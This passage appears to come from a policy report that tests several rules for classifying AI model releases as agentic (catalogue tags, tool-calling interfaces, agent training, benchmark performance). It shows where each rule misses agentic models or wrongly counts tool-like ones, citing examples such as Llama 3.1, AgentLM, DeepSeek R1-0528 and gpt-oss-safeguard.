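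The tag is hard to interpret where other evidence is thin. Mistral Large 3 had it, which is some evidence of the model's intended use but not of how Mistral AI trained it. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct also had it, although its description covered only architecture, stability and long texts. Nobody could verify that tag from the entry, though it may be correct. An authority that adopted these tags as a legal list would miss V3.2 and have little evidence for some of the models it included.

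The catalogue labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the most downloaded agentic release in our table, don't match that class well. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Overview* describes it as optimised for dialogue, while another catalogue's entry, *llama-3.1-instruct*, lists its abilities as "chat, tools". The second label corresponds to the interface rule but does not cover multi-step work. The labels fit newer models better. For example, NVIDIA recommends Kimi K3 for "long-horizon software engineering" and "agentic knowledge work".

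### Errors in both directions

A rule can miss an agentic release or wrongly count a tool-like one as agentic. The interface rule misses AgentLM, which was trained on multi-step trajectories written as ordinary chat. It also counts Groq's function-calling versions of Llama 3 as agentic, probably wrongly, since Groq documents no multi-step training for them.

The scores on Meta's model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* suggest why having a tool-calling format is a poor guide to skill. On the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 60.3% to 76.1% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, when Meta added the format. The 70-billion-parameter model rose only from 83.0% to 84.8%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model therefore scored higher without the format than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did with it.

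The training rule probably misses DeepSeek R1-0528, which did well on τ-bench although DeepSeek disclosed no agent training for it. If the rule counts all of a model's training, it also wrongly classes OpenAI's content filter gpt-oss-safeguard as agentic, because OpenAI made the filter from the agentic gpt-oss. Counting only the last round of training would avoid this error but would let a developer hide agent training behind a short final fine-tune.

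Qwen3-32B is the clearest agentic release that the performance rule misses. The rule has not been confirmed to classify any tool-like release as agentic, but this is weak reassurance because none of the three in the table has a verdict under it. Among models without post-training, MiMo-V2.5-Base comes closest to meeting the rule, but it scores well below 50% on single attempts.
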